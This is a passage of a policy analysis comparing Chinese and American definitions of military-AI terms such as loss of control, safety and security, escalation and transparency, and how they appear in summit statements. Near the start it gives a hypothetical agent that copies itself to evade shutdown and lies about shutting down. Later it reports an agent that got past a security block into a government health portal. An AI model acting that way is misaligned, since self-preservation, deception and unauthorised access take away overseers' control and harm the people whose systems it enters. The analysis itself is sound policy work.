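The English edition of Li's paper also has an error here. "Without insufficient management, extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" literally means that good management creates the danger. In the Chinese version, the danger arises if people cannot manage the knowledge effectively.

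In the last case, an AI agent learns of a plan to switch it off, copies itself to a rented server and falsely reports that it has shut down. Both teams would call this a loss of control. Li quotes a very similar scenario from the framework, in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable, gathers outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. Li's final definition doesn't include self-awareness, and an agent wouldn't need it to escape.

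The framework's heading for that scenario is 脱离人类控制, "breaking away from human control", which the English edition translates as "loss of human control". English readers therefore see almost the same phrase for 失控, although only 脱离人类控制 describes the runaway machine that Americans tend to have in mind. An interpreter would probably convey the American meaning better with 脱离人类控制 than with 失控.

| Case | American definition | Li's definition |
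|---|---|---|
| A drone strays and its operator recalls it | Control kept | Out of control until it turns back |
| A drone strays and its operator can only track it | Unclear | Out of control |
| A munition with no radio link hits the intended tank | Loss of control, if read literally | Out of control, if read literally |
| A chatbot gives a terrorist weapons knowledge | Control kept | Out of control, as a listed example |
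| An AI agent copies itself to evade shutdown | Loss of control | Out of control |

A promise to "prevent loss of control" would also commit the two governments to different work. Li's sense of the term includes keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists, and Li proposes tighter control of the end use of AI in the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields. A government could keep the promise in the American sense without doing any of this.

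Neither definition sets a minimum scale or duration, so the first part of Li's definition covers an agent that engineers catch after ten minutes as well as one that nobody ever finds. Li's paper ends with a diagram that relates the level of risk to the level of control, which ranges from "loss of control" to "absolute control". Such a scale describes the drone and the escaping agent better than a yes-or-no term does.

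### Two tests from the law of state responsibility

Li also suggests borrowing two legal tests of control, which lawyers use to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of people who are not its officials. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and arming the contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force, did not make the United States responsible for their violations. For that, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control", to organised armed groups. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt that test for state responsibility in its 2007 ruling on the Bosnian genocide case.

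In Li's summary, a state has overall control of an armed group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as financing, training, equipping or supporting it. Effective control requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular acts. This is somewhat stricter than the court's own test, which can be met by either instructions for an operation or effective control of it. Li then proposes replacing the armed group in both tests with "the AI system".

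The substitution works well for a common arrangement in which people direct a weapon's mission but the weapon picks its own targets. For example, an army might buy and equip a drone, plan its mission and send it into a valley to hunt for tanks, where it attacks one that no human has seen. The army has overall control of the drone but not effective control, because it did not order the strike. Military lawyers in both countries already know both terms.

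The legal tests for control give the wrong answers when used to test for loss of control. They depend on who ordered or planned an act, whereas 失控 (loss of control) concerns whether people can do anything about it now. If a commander orders a missile launched at a particular bridge and nobody can recall it, the direct order establishes effective control in law, but the missile is out of control under the second part of Li's definition. Conversely, a sailor who watches a ship's gun in automatic mode, ready to press the stop button, has not ordered any of its shots. Effective control is therefore missing in law, but the gun is not out of control under Li's definition.

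A more serious objection is that comparing AI to a rebel group could help a government avoid responsibility for what its AI does. Courts need a control test for rebels because rebels have their own leaders and purposes and may be acting for themselves. A state is responsible for its own soldiers even when they disobey, and courts don't apply a control test to a rifle. A government that treated its AI like a rebel group could argue that it had no effective control over a drone and so was not responsible for a village the drone destroyed. Li doesn't argue this, and under the earlier Chinese entry on controllability, humans are ultimately responsible. But any government that had accepted the analogy in a treaty could make the argument.

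### 安全: safety and security

The framework's Chinese title contains 安全, translated as "safety" in the English title. The word also means "security", as in the Chinese name of CISS. The American list has no separate entry for "safety" or "security".

Engineers who write in English usually distinguish safety from security. *Not All anquan Is the Same* (Zhao Xingyu, 2026) summarizes the distinction, drawing on work by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns harm a system might do to its surroundings, and security concerns harm the surroundings might do to the system. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank has a safety problem. If an enemy caused the mistake by tampering with the drone's software, the drone has a security problem, which then becomes a safety problem for the people on the bus.

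Chinese uses 安全 for both "safety" and "security", so translation can erase the distinction. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to put more weight on national security and crime. Xiao, writing in the March 2026 collection, translated both names as 人工智能安全研究所 and added the new English name in brackets so that readers could see the change. Elsewhere on the page Xiao translated "AI security" as 人工智能安全化. But 安全化 is also the usual Chinese term for "securitization", the political act of turning a subject into a security matter, and Xiao uses it that way in the June collection to warn against over-securitizing technology. A Chinese reader could easily take "AI security", translated this way, as an accusation when an American engineer means protection against hackers.

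A translator working from Chinese to English has to choose between "safety" and "security" for 安全, and may choose badly. The English edition of Li's paper translates 安全护栏 as "safety guardrails", but the guardrails deal with data leaks and attacks by malicious prompts as well as undesired output, and an English-speaking engineer would call much of that security. A message about a 安全事件 could reach Washington as a "safety incident", which sounds like an accident, or a "security incident", which sounds like an attack, and Washington would need to know which was meant. Chinese has clearer terms, such as 安全事故 for an accident, but the sender has to think of using them.

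安全 can also cover more than "safety" or "security" suggests. In the March collection, Li discusses it at the international, national, social and individual levels. Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), safety scholars at Central South University in Changsha, treat safety and security as a single field even in English, writing "security and safety (SS)" in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*. The term can also have a political meaning. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that parts of the Chinese state's understanding of AI safety and security are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". An American who agrees to cooperate on "AI safety" should therefore find out which parts of 安全 the Chinese text includes.

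Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, proposed in May 2026 that Chinese engineers keep 安全 for safety and adopt 安保 for security. Diplomats and police already use 安保. China's embassy in Peru, for example, uses it for a joint arrangement with Peruvian police to protect Chinese companies. Zhao rejects the alternative 安防 because people associate it with burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. Laws and national standards would keep their official names, and writers would add the new term beside them.

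Zhao regards established usage as the strongest objection to 安保 as the word for security, since the titles of China's cybersecurity and data security laws already use 安全 in that sense. Zhao would introduce 安保 first in new papers, textbooks and glossaries, and let it fall out of use if it proves useless. To the complaint that 安保 doesn't sound like a computing term, Zhao replies that "firewall" and "sandbox" didn't either. To the objection that safety and security overlap, Zhao replies that this makes separate words more necessary, because a reviewer who sees only a "安全 problem" in a self-driving car may check for faults and never ask about hackers.

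The argument is good, but the proposal is for computer scientists, and soldiers and diplomats are unlikely to give up 国家安全 ("national security"). A simpler remedy for a bilateral glossary is to put the English word in brackets, which Zhao also recommends and Xiao has already done.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

CISS's notice about the nine risk terms of March 2025 doesn't include the Chinese definitions, so the comparison below has a Chinese entry only for controllability, which the 2024 Chinese list had already defined. Other writing by Chinese participants gives some idea of how they use several of the terms, but it is weaker evidence than a definition.

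In the American list, a catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even if only temporarily. An existential risk has the same thresholds for the whole world. The book the experts cite for these figures describes how Pentagon planners in the 1960s decided how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union. They settled on roughly a fifth to a quarter of its population and half of its industry.

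Numerical thresholds make the terms testable but produce some strange results. An event with about 80,000 victims would be catastrophic in Iceland, while one with 250 million victims in China would not meet the population threshold. A cyberattack that shut down half of a country's infrastructure for one night would also count as catastrophic, because the definition doesn't require lasting damage.

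"Existential" is further from normal usage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for example by causing extinction. An event that permanently harmed 1.7 billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would count as existential under the American list, but perhaps not under the institute's definition. An AI that permanently took power without injuring anyone would meet the institute's definition, but it is hard to see how it would meet the American threshold.

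The closest Chinese wording is in Li's paper, which quotes the framework on preventing loss-of-control risks that threaten "the survival and development of humanity". The phrase includes no numerical threshold, and "development" could extend it to harms well beyond mass death.

Dong, a member of the Chinese team, has also questioned why Americans talk so much about existential risk. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) argues that defining AI risk has become a contest between countries. Dong thinks that by stressing existential risks from the most advanced models, Americans present their own technology companies as both the danger and the indispensable partners in containing it. Dong contrasts this with nuclear weapons, whose dangers are objective and measurable. The American glossary's definition of existential risk fits Dong's account poorly, since it mentions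 neither AI nor companies and takes its figures from nuclear planning.

### Escalation and the out-of-control crisis

The American experts adapted their definitions of intentional and unintentional escalation from a 2024 RAND primer for military planners. In both, military activity grows in intensity or scope until it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, or provokes a response that crosses one. The escalation is intentional if a state meant this to happen, and unintentional if the state didn't intend to cross the threshold or didn't foresee that its actions would.

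Crossing a threshold can count as escalation even if only one side regards it as significant, so a state can escalate without knowing it. Suppose an American commander orders a strike on a radar, believing that it only guides air defences, but China also uses it to warn of nuclear attack. The commander would have escalated unintentionally, even though the strike was deliberate.

Chinese writers at CISS use two terms that match the two halves of the American definition. CISS's report on its dialogue with European experts refers to 无意升级 (unintended escalation), while Xiao writes of 意外升级 (unexpected or accidental escalation). These writers may well treat the terms as synonyms. The radar strike fits 意外 better than 无意, since the commander intended to fire.

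Xiao worries that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments will find it harder to tell a technical failure from accidental escalation or a deliberate attack. Xiao therefore treats malfunction as a separate category. The American definition is less clear on this point, because it refers to "a state's actions", which may or may not include a drone opening fire because of a software fault.

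The American list includes the term "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which has two forms. In the first, the design or technical failure of an AI-powered military asset sets off a technological chain reaction that governments can't stop quickly, or at all. The second begins with a government's intentional, accidental or unauthorised use of such an asset. Governments then have little confidence about which of their own actions would escalate the crisis or whether the other side is escalating deliberately.

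In the second form, the AI may be working perfectly. If one side uses AI to blind the other's satellites as planned, and neither government can then judge what the other will do, the crisis is out of control. The American experts use "out of control" here for a political situation and "loss of control" for a relationship between people and a machine. In Chinese, 失控 is used for both. Qi Haotian, writing in the June collection, applies it to the technology and its applications, and also to a military situation that gets out of hand.

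The second form covers only government use of AI, so it leaves out terrorists. In the March collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University describes armed groups that plant hidden flaws in the AI models of nuclear command systems, or stage attacks so that another party gets the blame. Either could leave two governments unable to interpret each other's actions, which is the core of the American definition.

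Qi proposes a crisis channel that the two governments could use before they agree on what to call an event. They would first establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, disguised or still spreading, and leave blame for later. Each side would quickly send a minimum set of facts: when the event happened, which sectors it affected, how confident the sender was about the cause, any signs of deception, and what the sender had done to contain it. An American and a Chinese officer could each report these facts about the stray drone without deciding whether it was a loss of control.

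### Strategic stability

The American experts define strategic stability as "an impermanent condition" in which neither of two actors has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. The definition applies to any military force, so in that respect it is broader than the classic nuclear idea. If one country could profit from seizing an island from the other, stability would be gone even if nobody was considering nuclear weapons. The definition covers only rational incentives, so two countries could be strategically stable and still go to war because of a false alarm from an AI warning system.

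Chinese scholars often divide stability into crisis stability and arms race stability. Yi Ding and Tianjiao Jiang (2025) use this division to analyse how American military AI affects stability between the United States and China. They argue that it weakens crisis stability by making a pre-emptive nuclear strike and crisis escalation more likely. They also argue that it may weaken arms race stability by setting off a race in intelligent weapons and making armaments less transparent.

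The American definition has no arms race component. Suppose AI lets the United States track China's mobile missile launchers. China might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and Qi describes the resulting pressure on the weaker side as "use it or lose it". Both sides would call that unstable. If China then restored its deterrent by building several hundred more missiles, the situation could again meet the American experts' condition for stability, because neither country would gain by attacking. Ding and Jiang would see the new missiles themselves as a sign of instability.

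## How far the two glossaries agree

About half of the 26 entries in the first Chinese list mean the same as the American entries under the matching headings. The two teams differ most over control, autonomy and escalation, but those terms make up only part of the lists.

Neither CISS nor Brookings seems to have published a count of how many entries agree. The count below is an outsider's, based on comparing each entry in the CISS list with its counterpart in the Brookings list.

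| Class | Test | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Both definitions pick out the same things in ordinary cases | Non-lethal weapons; robots; unmanned systems; unmanned aircraft; unmanned surface vessels; unmanned underwater vehicles; artificial intelligence; machine learning; deep learning; neural networks; autonomous control; AI life cycle; command and control | 13 |
| Same heading, different thing defined | An ordinary example fits one definition but not the other | Weapons; intelligent weapons; intelligent clusters and swarms; unmanned (combat) platforms; unmanned ground platforms; human-machine interaction; chain of decision | 7 |
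| Foreign term | The Chinese experts write that the term isn't native to Chinese usage or has no official standing | Chain of command; decision point; meaningful human control | 3 |
| Policy | Most of the Chinese entry is about what states or developers should do | Weapons system; autonomous weapons; trustworthy AI | 3 |

Some entries could go in two rows. The Chinese definition of a weapons system resembles the American one, for example, but most of the entry is China's proposal to ban certain autonomous weapons.

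A stricter reader could remove four entries from the top row. The two definitions of autonomous control use different tests, and only the Chinese definition of command and control extends control to weapons. The American definition of an unmanned surface vessel includes a boat steered by radio, while the Chinese definition requires autonomous navigation. A factory arm that repeats a stored movement is a robot under the Chinese definition but perhaps not under the American one, which requires a robot to control its own sensing and action. A more generous reader could add two entries: chain of command, because both sides describe a line of authority running downwards, and weapons, because the definitions of ammunition overlap heavily. The number of matches is therefore between nine and fifteen.

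All six entries on technologies match, as do five of the ten on platforms and one of the three on weapons. Of the seven entries on command and on the relationship between people and machines, only "command and control" matches, and that match is one of the doubtful ones.

### Why the technical entries match

Both sides define artificial intelligence by comparison with human intelligence. The American experts define it as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. The Chinese experts define it as the theories, methods, technologies and systems that use computers to simulate, extend and expand human intelligence. The American definition describes an ability and the Chinese one mostly describes a field, but English speakers use "AI" for both, so the difference is unlikely to confuse anyone.

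In machine learning, a program adjusts the numbers in a model until the model's output fits a set of examples, so engineers don't have to write out every rule. The American experts describe algorithms that "improve automatically through experience" and build a model from training data. The Chinese experts describe a process that optimises a model's parameters so that its behaviour reflects data or experience. Both sides define deep learning as training neural networks with many hidden layers, which lie between the input and output.

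The entries on neural networks differ slightly. The Chinese experts' definition includes single-layer networks, while the American experts' definition, "a deep learning architecture", excludes them. This difference seems unlikely to matter in a negotiation.

The definitions are similar because engineers in both countries read the same literature. The Chinese experts took much of their wording from a 2022 national standard for AI terms. That standard's definitions of machine learning, deep learning and neural networks closely follow those in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI concepts. The Chinese experts also cite the international standard by name for the AI life cycle, and they quote a Chinese white paper that credits deep learning to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2006. The American experts took their definition of deep learning from the 2021 final report of the National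 Security Commission on AI. That report is largely about outcompeting China, but its definition still matches the Chinese one.

The two glossaries agree most closely on "unmanned system". The American experts quote a 2004 NIST definition, which describes an electro-mechanical system with no operator aboard that is "able to exert its power to perform designed missions". The English edition of the Chinese list uses the phrase "capable of exerting its power to perform designated missions". The Chinese entry has no footnote, but the phrase in the Chinese edition, 发挥其力量 ("exert its strength"), reads like a translation, so both definitions probably come from NIST.

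The two sides would still count different things as unmanned systems. The American definition excludes missiles, rockets and artillery, while the Chinese one has no such exclusion. In CISS's Chinese edition, an unmanned system has the necessary data processors, sensors, automatic controls and communications, whereas in the English edition it only "often" has them. A modern cruise missile with a data link has all of these. If the two militaries exchanged figures on their unmanned systems, China could include such missiles and the United States would leave them out.

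The other matching definitions also differ in some details. An unpowered balloon with cameras is an unmanned aircraft in the American list, which names balloons, but not in the Chinese list, which requires an aircraft to have its own power system. The Chinese experts end the life cycle of an AI system with its retirement from service, while the American experts end it with continuous training and updates and don't mention retirement. For non-lethal weapons, both sides require quick incapacitation and effects that are meant to be reversible, although the Chinese experts also have police work in mind.

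### Headings that cover different things

Four of the seven mismatches are in fairly ordinary vocabulary. Under "weapons", the American experts define munitions and equipment but not "weapon" itself. Their "equipment" covers only non-expendable items, which excludes ammunition. In the Chinese list, equipment (装备) includes weapons, uniforms and 技术力量, a term that usually means skilled staff and is translated as "technical forces" in the English edition.

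The Chinese experts define an "unmanned (combat) platform" as a weapon system that carries out combat missions, while the American experts include any platform without an operator on board, such as an unarmed survey drone. The definitions differ more for "unmanned ground platforms", where the Americans define only a "remotely operated platform", which may be in the air, at sea or in space. A self-driving supply truck fits the Chinese definition but not the American one, because nobody is actively controlling it, while an aircraft with a pilot on the ground fits only the American one.

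The two teams defined "human-machine interaction" differently, although it was one of the first terms they discussed. The American experts define it as what operators do with unmanned systems to achieve a mission. The Chinese experts define it as the exchange of information between people and any computer system, and also as the research field that covers speech recognition and virtual reality. Dictating a letter to a laptop, for example, counts only under the Chinese definition.

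### Trustworthy AI and transparency

The Chinese experts begin their entry on trustworthy AI with principles instead of a definition. They say AI development should be people-centred, increase human wellbeing, protect privacy and keep AI "always under human control". The Chinese edition lists its sources, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, published by China's internet regulator in October 2023, and a government committee's governance principles from 2019. The English edition omits the sources, so its readers can't see how closely the paragraph follows official documents.

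The American entry also contains policy, including the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and the requirement for human judgment in Directive 3000.09. But its main text, from the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI, treats trustworthiness as something engineers should eventually be able to test. It says that a testable definition "remains a work in progress" and that nobody has a method for measuring users' trust in AI. The American heading also contains the phrase "mutual understanding, mutual compliance, mutual trust", which neither side explains.

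Both sides define several qualities of a trustworthy system, and they differ most importantly on transparency. The American experts, quoting a NIST draft, define it as the extent to which information about an AI system is available to people, including its training data and who decided to deploy it. Under the Chinese definition, a system is transparent when people can clearly understand, explain and trust how it makes decisions, uses data and behaves, but transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests" or to the interests of stakeholders.

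The American definition has no such limit. The Pentagon also keeps many of its systems secret, so the two militaries may disclose about equally little, but they differ in what they can call transparent. Suppose both governments promised transparency about tests of AI used in missile warning, then withheld the results on security grounds. Under the American definition, the systems would be less transparent, though perhaps for good reasons. A Chinese official could argue that withholding the results was consistent with transparency, because the Chinese definition includes the limit.

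The Chinese definition is also more demanding because it requires people to understand why a model behaves as it does. A developer who published a model's entire code and training data would score highly on the American definition even if nobody could explain the model's behavior.

The teams are closer on explainability. Both want a system to give reasons that its users can follow, and the American experts add that these reasons should reflect the system's actual process, such as the alternatives it rejected. Their agreement on traceability is somewhere in between. The Chinese experts want records of data, processing and outputs at every stage, while the Pentagon's principle is mainly about whether the relevant staff understand the technology.

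### Passages missing from the English edition

The Chinese and English editions of the Chinese list also differ from each other. Under "artificial intelligence", the Chinese edition has a second paragraph quoting the computer scientists Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and their colleagues, who divide AI into three generations. The first used knowledge, algorithms and computing power, and the second replaced knowledge with data. The third should use knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power to make AI safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible. According to the passage, AI has already entered this third generation, which "comprehensively reflects human intelligence" (全面反映人类智能).

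English readers see only the standard definition from the white paper, so they miss a sign that the Chinese experts considered learning from data insufficient by itself. Dong Ting expressed a related doubt at the January 2025 webinar, saying that many Chinese specialists were not convinced that large language models were the only path to human-level AI.

The other omissions are smaller. Only the Chinese edition explains that machine learning finds patterns in observed samples and uses them to predict new data. The Chinese edition also adds a sentence on how commanders' powers vary along the chain of command. It says the chain of command "is called" (称) command relationship in Chinese, while the English edition says only that the two terms are similar.

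The English edition is better in one case, the entry on explainability. It quotes the international standard, under which a system should give reasons for a decision without having to show that the decision was "necessarily optimal". The Chinese edition instead has a phrase about "achieving necessary superior characteristics" (实现必要的优越特性), which makes little sense. This problem arose in translating the standard into Chinese.

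### What the participants say they agreed

In April 2024, before either list came out, both institutions reported agreement on substance. According to Brookings, the two sides agreed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and be subject to "appropriate human oversight or control". They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. In Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), the Chinese side reported "significant consensus and progress" after nine rounds. The agreement on oversight or control is the weakest, since the later glossaries show that the teams understand control differently.

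At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Xiao Qian of CISS said that the dialogue had achieved its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but that progress was limited "to some degree" by tension between the two countries. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), a China Daily article about the event, describes a "shared glossary" that gives experts a common framework. That goes further than Dong's own account of the work as a way of learning why the definitions differ.

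By Dong's standard, a mismatch is useful if it teaches each side something. The experts may well have learned a lot from one another in their discussions, but readers can learn little of this from the lists. Apart from the three terms that the Chinese experts call foreign or unofficial, neither list marks where the definitions differ, and neither team seems to have published an explanation of why they do.

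Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed the fictional crises for the dialogue, mentioned one possible reason at the webinar. The United States had published policies on military AI, but the American experts were "still waiting" for comparable public statements from China. This may be why the Chinese experts reprinted a UN negotiating paper for autonomous weapons, while the Americans could copy a definition from a Pentagon directive.

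The webinar also revealed a disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term in neither list that usually means AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in every area. Ryan Hass of Brookings had the impression that the Chinese participants were more sceptical about when, or whether, it would arrive. Dong attributed the difference partly to philosophy and partly to Chinese start-ups' need to make money quickly, and Xiao added that Chinese experts argued fiercely about it among themselves. Schneider thought the label mattered less than the point at which leaders believe they have AGI and hand over decisions to it.

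AGI has become harder to leave out of a glossary since then. In the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Lu Chuanying notes that China's strategic documents still don't explicitly use the concept. In September, however, Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the heads of two Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had recently discussed AGI in public.

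Participants' later assessments are more cautious than the one from April 2024. In their introduction to the June 2026 report, the CISS team wrote of "continuously deepening mutual understanding" and did not mention consensus. A month later, on a Brookings podcast, Hass described progress over seven years as "very jagged", with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing, followed by sudden steps forward. R. David Edelman, also on the American team, said the dialogue rests on mutual interest because the two governments don't trust each other on these issues. Shared terminology was still a goal in May 2026, when Xiao hosted *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a Tsinghua CISS podcast episode with a segment on the importance of building it.

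### From 26 entries to one

The terminology work has also produced fewer entries each time: 26 in August 2024, nine in March 2025 and one in January 2026.

A count of entries is a crude measure of effort. Li Qiang's paper on loss of control is longer and more careful than most of the 2024 entries, and the teams also had other things to discuss when they met. But the experts had probably already defined the easy terms. In the American list, 25 of the first 26 entries cite a published source, and the experts assembled the other, on surface vessels, from neighbouring definitions. Four of the ten risk entries cite no source, and the Chinese side had the same difficulty with loss of control.

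Politics may have slowed the work as well. In the September article, Xiao wrote that the main obstacles to cooperation against the misuse of AI were "less technical than political", and that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. Neither side seems to have published definitions yet for at least ten of the 20 risk terms that the teams proposed in Munich in February 2025.

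## The same words in statements by the two governments

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. In the White House's English version, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese version, according to the Chinese state television (CCTV) programme *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), is 确认应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, which uses 控制 for "control".

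The Chinese sentence could also mean that the presidents uphold the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons, because 维持…的决定 can mean "to uphold a decision", a common phrase in official Chinese. In the English version, humans control only the decision to use the weapons. The English makes this narrower meaning more likely, and the ambiguity is probably an accident of Chinese grammar, but it could matter for a missile that chooses its own target.

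Neither version mentions AI, so the sentence applies equally to an old-fashioned circuit that fires missiles when a sensor detects an explosion. The presidents addressed AI separately, agreeing that its military uses should be developed prudently and responsibly.

### Warning, advice and targeting

Suppose software that reads satellite and radar data reports twenty incoming missiles, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president then orders a nuclear strike, a human has controlled the decision, so the Lima sentence allows the software, even if the president's only evidence was its confidence score. The American experts' definition of meaningful human control would be harder to meet, because it requires an informed decision, but the two presidents didn't use the word "meaningful". The sentence also allows the software to act on its own warning without using a weapon, for example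 by ordering mobile launchers to leave their bases.

Software that recommends a response is also allowed, as long as a person can refuse. The experts in the unofficial talks had agreed that humans must *make* the final decision, whereas the presidents agreed that humans must *control* it. If a system were set to launch in five minutes unless an officer cancelled, a government could argue that the officer controlled the decision. That reading is strained, and neither government would be likely to defend it in public, but the experts' wording would have ruled it out.

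The sentence is least clear about a missile that chooses its own target. For example, a president could order a nuclear strike on an enemy's mobile launchers, and software on each missile could pick a new place to detonate after the launchers move. In the English version, the human decision came before the launch, so the software's choice would not break the commitment unless "the decision to use" a weapon includes deciding what to use it on. Under the second Chinese meaning, humans have to control the use itself, so the software's choice would break the commitment. The missile would also be an autonomous weapon as Directive 3000.09 defines the term, so the English sentence can be read to allow an autonomous nuclear weapon.

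The Pentagon had used broader wording for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" would cover the early warning and the recommendation, and "executing" would cover launching the missile. The Lima sentence has no equivalent of either word.

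### "Super intelligence" and 人工智能

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The table adds the Chinese wording from CCTV.

| | White House | Chinese government, in English | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | 中美人工智能对话 |
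| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" | 人工智能相关风险和惠益 |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 今年11月, "this November" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" | 人工智能事件 |

The English texts are so alike that the two sides must have worked from the same draft, or one very close to it. The main difference is that the American side had adopted the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI. Trump had begun using it because, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), he thinks the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake". On 29 September, three days after the summit texts, the White House issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which made SI the federal government's preferred term in official documents, according to Compton's *Trump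 signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The White House also announced that Xi had agreed to the new term, "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Chinese officials kept the old one. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun still referred to the 人工智能政府间对话 ("intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence"), as Xinhua reported in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026). The official Chinese account of the presidents' talks, Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), reports that Trump described 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") as a matter that concerns the future of humanity. If Trump said "super intelligence" in the meeting, Xinhua translated it as the ordinary Chinese term for AI. Perhaps Xi agreed only that Americans could use their own term in English, in which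 case both accounts could be accurate.

Trump's reason for the change doesn't apply in Chinese. 人工, the first half of 人工智能, means "made or done by people". Chinese telephone menus use it for the option of speaking to a human operator, so it has little of the fakeness that Trump hears in "artificial".

The White House's new two-word term, "super intelligence," is confusing because researchers already use "superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The two terms sound the same in English. They are also identical in Chinese, because CCTV translated Trump's term as 超级智能, the usual word for superintelligence. An interpreter who hears an American official propose "a rule for SI" therefore has to guess between 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) and 超级智能. The first would apply the rule to every AI system in both armed forces. If the interpreter chose the second,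 a Chinese official could take it as a rule for machines that neither side has deployed, and agree to it easily.

Trump's own use of "superintelligence" may also be unclear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, after the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said the presidents had talked about superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it but had not discussed a specific definition. They may have meant AI in general or machines that surpass humans.

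*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the September order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". That period ended on 28 November. A definition that covers all AI would give the two September texts the same scope. Under a narrower one, the United States would have promised to talk about less than China had. The American glossary has no entry for the term, so it already differs from the usage of the government it quotes.

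### What counts as an incident

Neither the White House nor the Chinese government defined the incidents the new channel covers. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the American text lacked a definition, and Berkowitz added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, so they probably meant fairly serious incidents. The Chinese word, 事件, can mean any event. CCTV described the channel as one for 突发事件, the usual official term for emergencies, which is closer to the American idea.

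Two cases in CCTV's programme show how much depends on the definition. In one, which CNN had reported, an American military patrol prepared to intercept and board a merchant ship because an intelligence report described its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the report just before the operation and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. In the other, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data in June 2026 met a security block, got into an Australian government health portal anyway and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian government in September.

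If the ship had been Chinese, Washington could have argued that there was nothing to report, since nobody boarded it. Beijing could have replied that the channel is meant for near misses. If the portal had been Chinese, both governments would probably have called it an incident, but a government can't report what a company hasn't noticed, as happened with OpenAI's delay. Neither case involved superintelligence as researchers use the word, so someone who read "SI incidents" in that sense would conclude that the channel covered neither.

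The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If a software fault sent a drone across a border, officers could report it through either the AI channel or the military one. They would need to know in advance which to use, or two sets of officials might give the other country different accounts of the incident.

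### "Strategic stability" as the name of a relationship

The September texts agree on one phrase in both languages. The White House reported that the countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and Guo used the same three words in Chinese (尊重、公平、对等). The American glossary defines strategic stability more narrowly, as concerning only the incentives to start using military force.

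Xi explained the phrase during the talks as a direction for the whole relationship, with cooperation as the main element, competition within limits, manageable differences and the prospect of peace. His word for "manageable", 可控, is also the word for "controllable" in descriptions of AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, discusses strategic stability, then trade, drug control and the return of illegal immigrants. An arms control specialist who saw "strategic stability" in a summit text would expect the text to discuss nuclear forces. The broad meaning includes peace, so it doesn't contradict the narrow one, but a government could claim progress on "strategic stability" when only trade had improved.

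### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The White House does not seem to have published its own text on military AI from that meeting. The American account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described the agreement in three different ways on CNBC the next day. The table sets these descriptions, as quoted by Lawder and Chiacu, beside the earlier statements.

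| Speaker and date | What humans do | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
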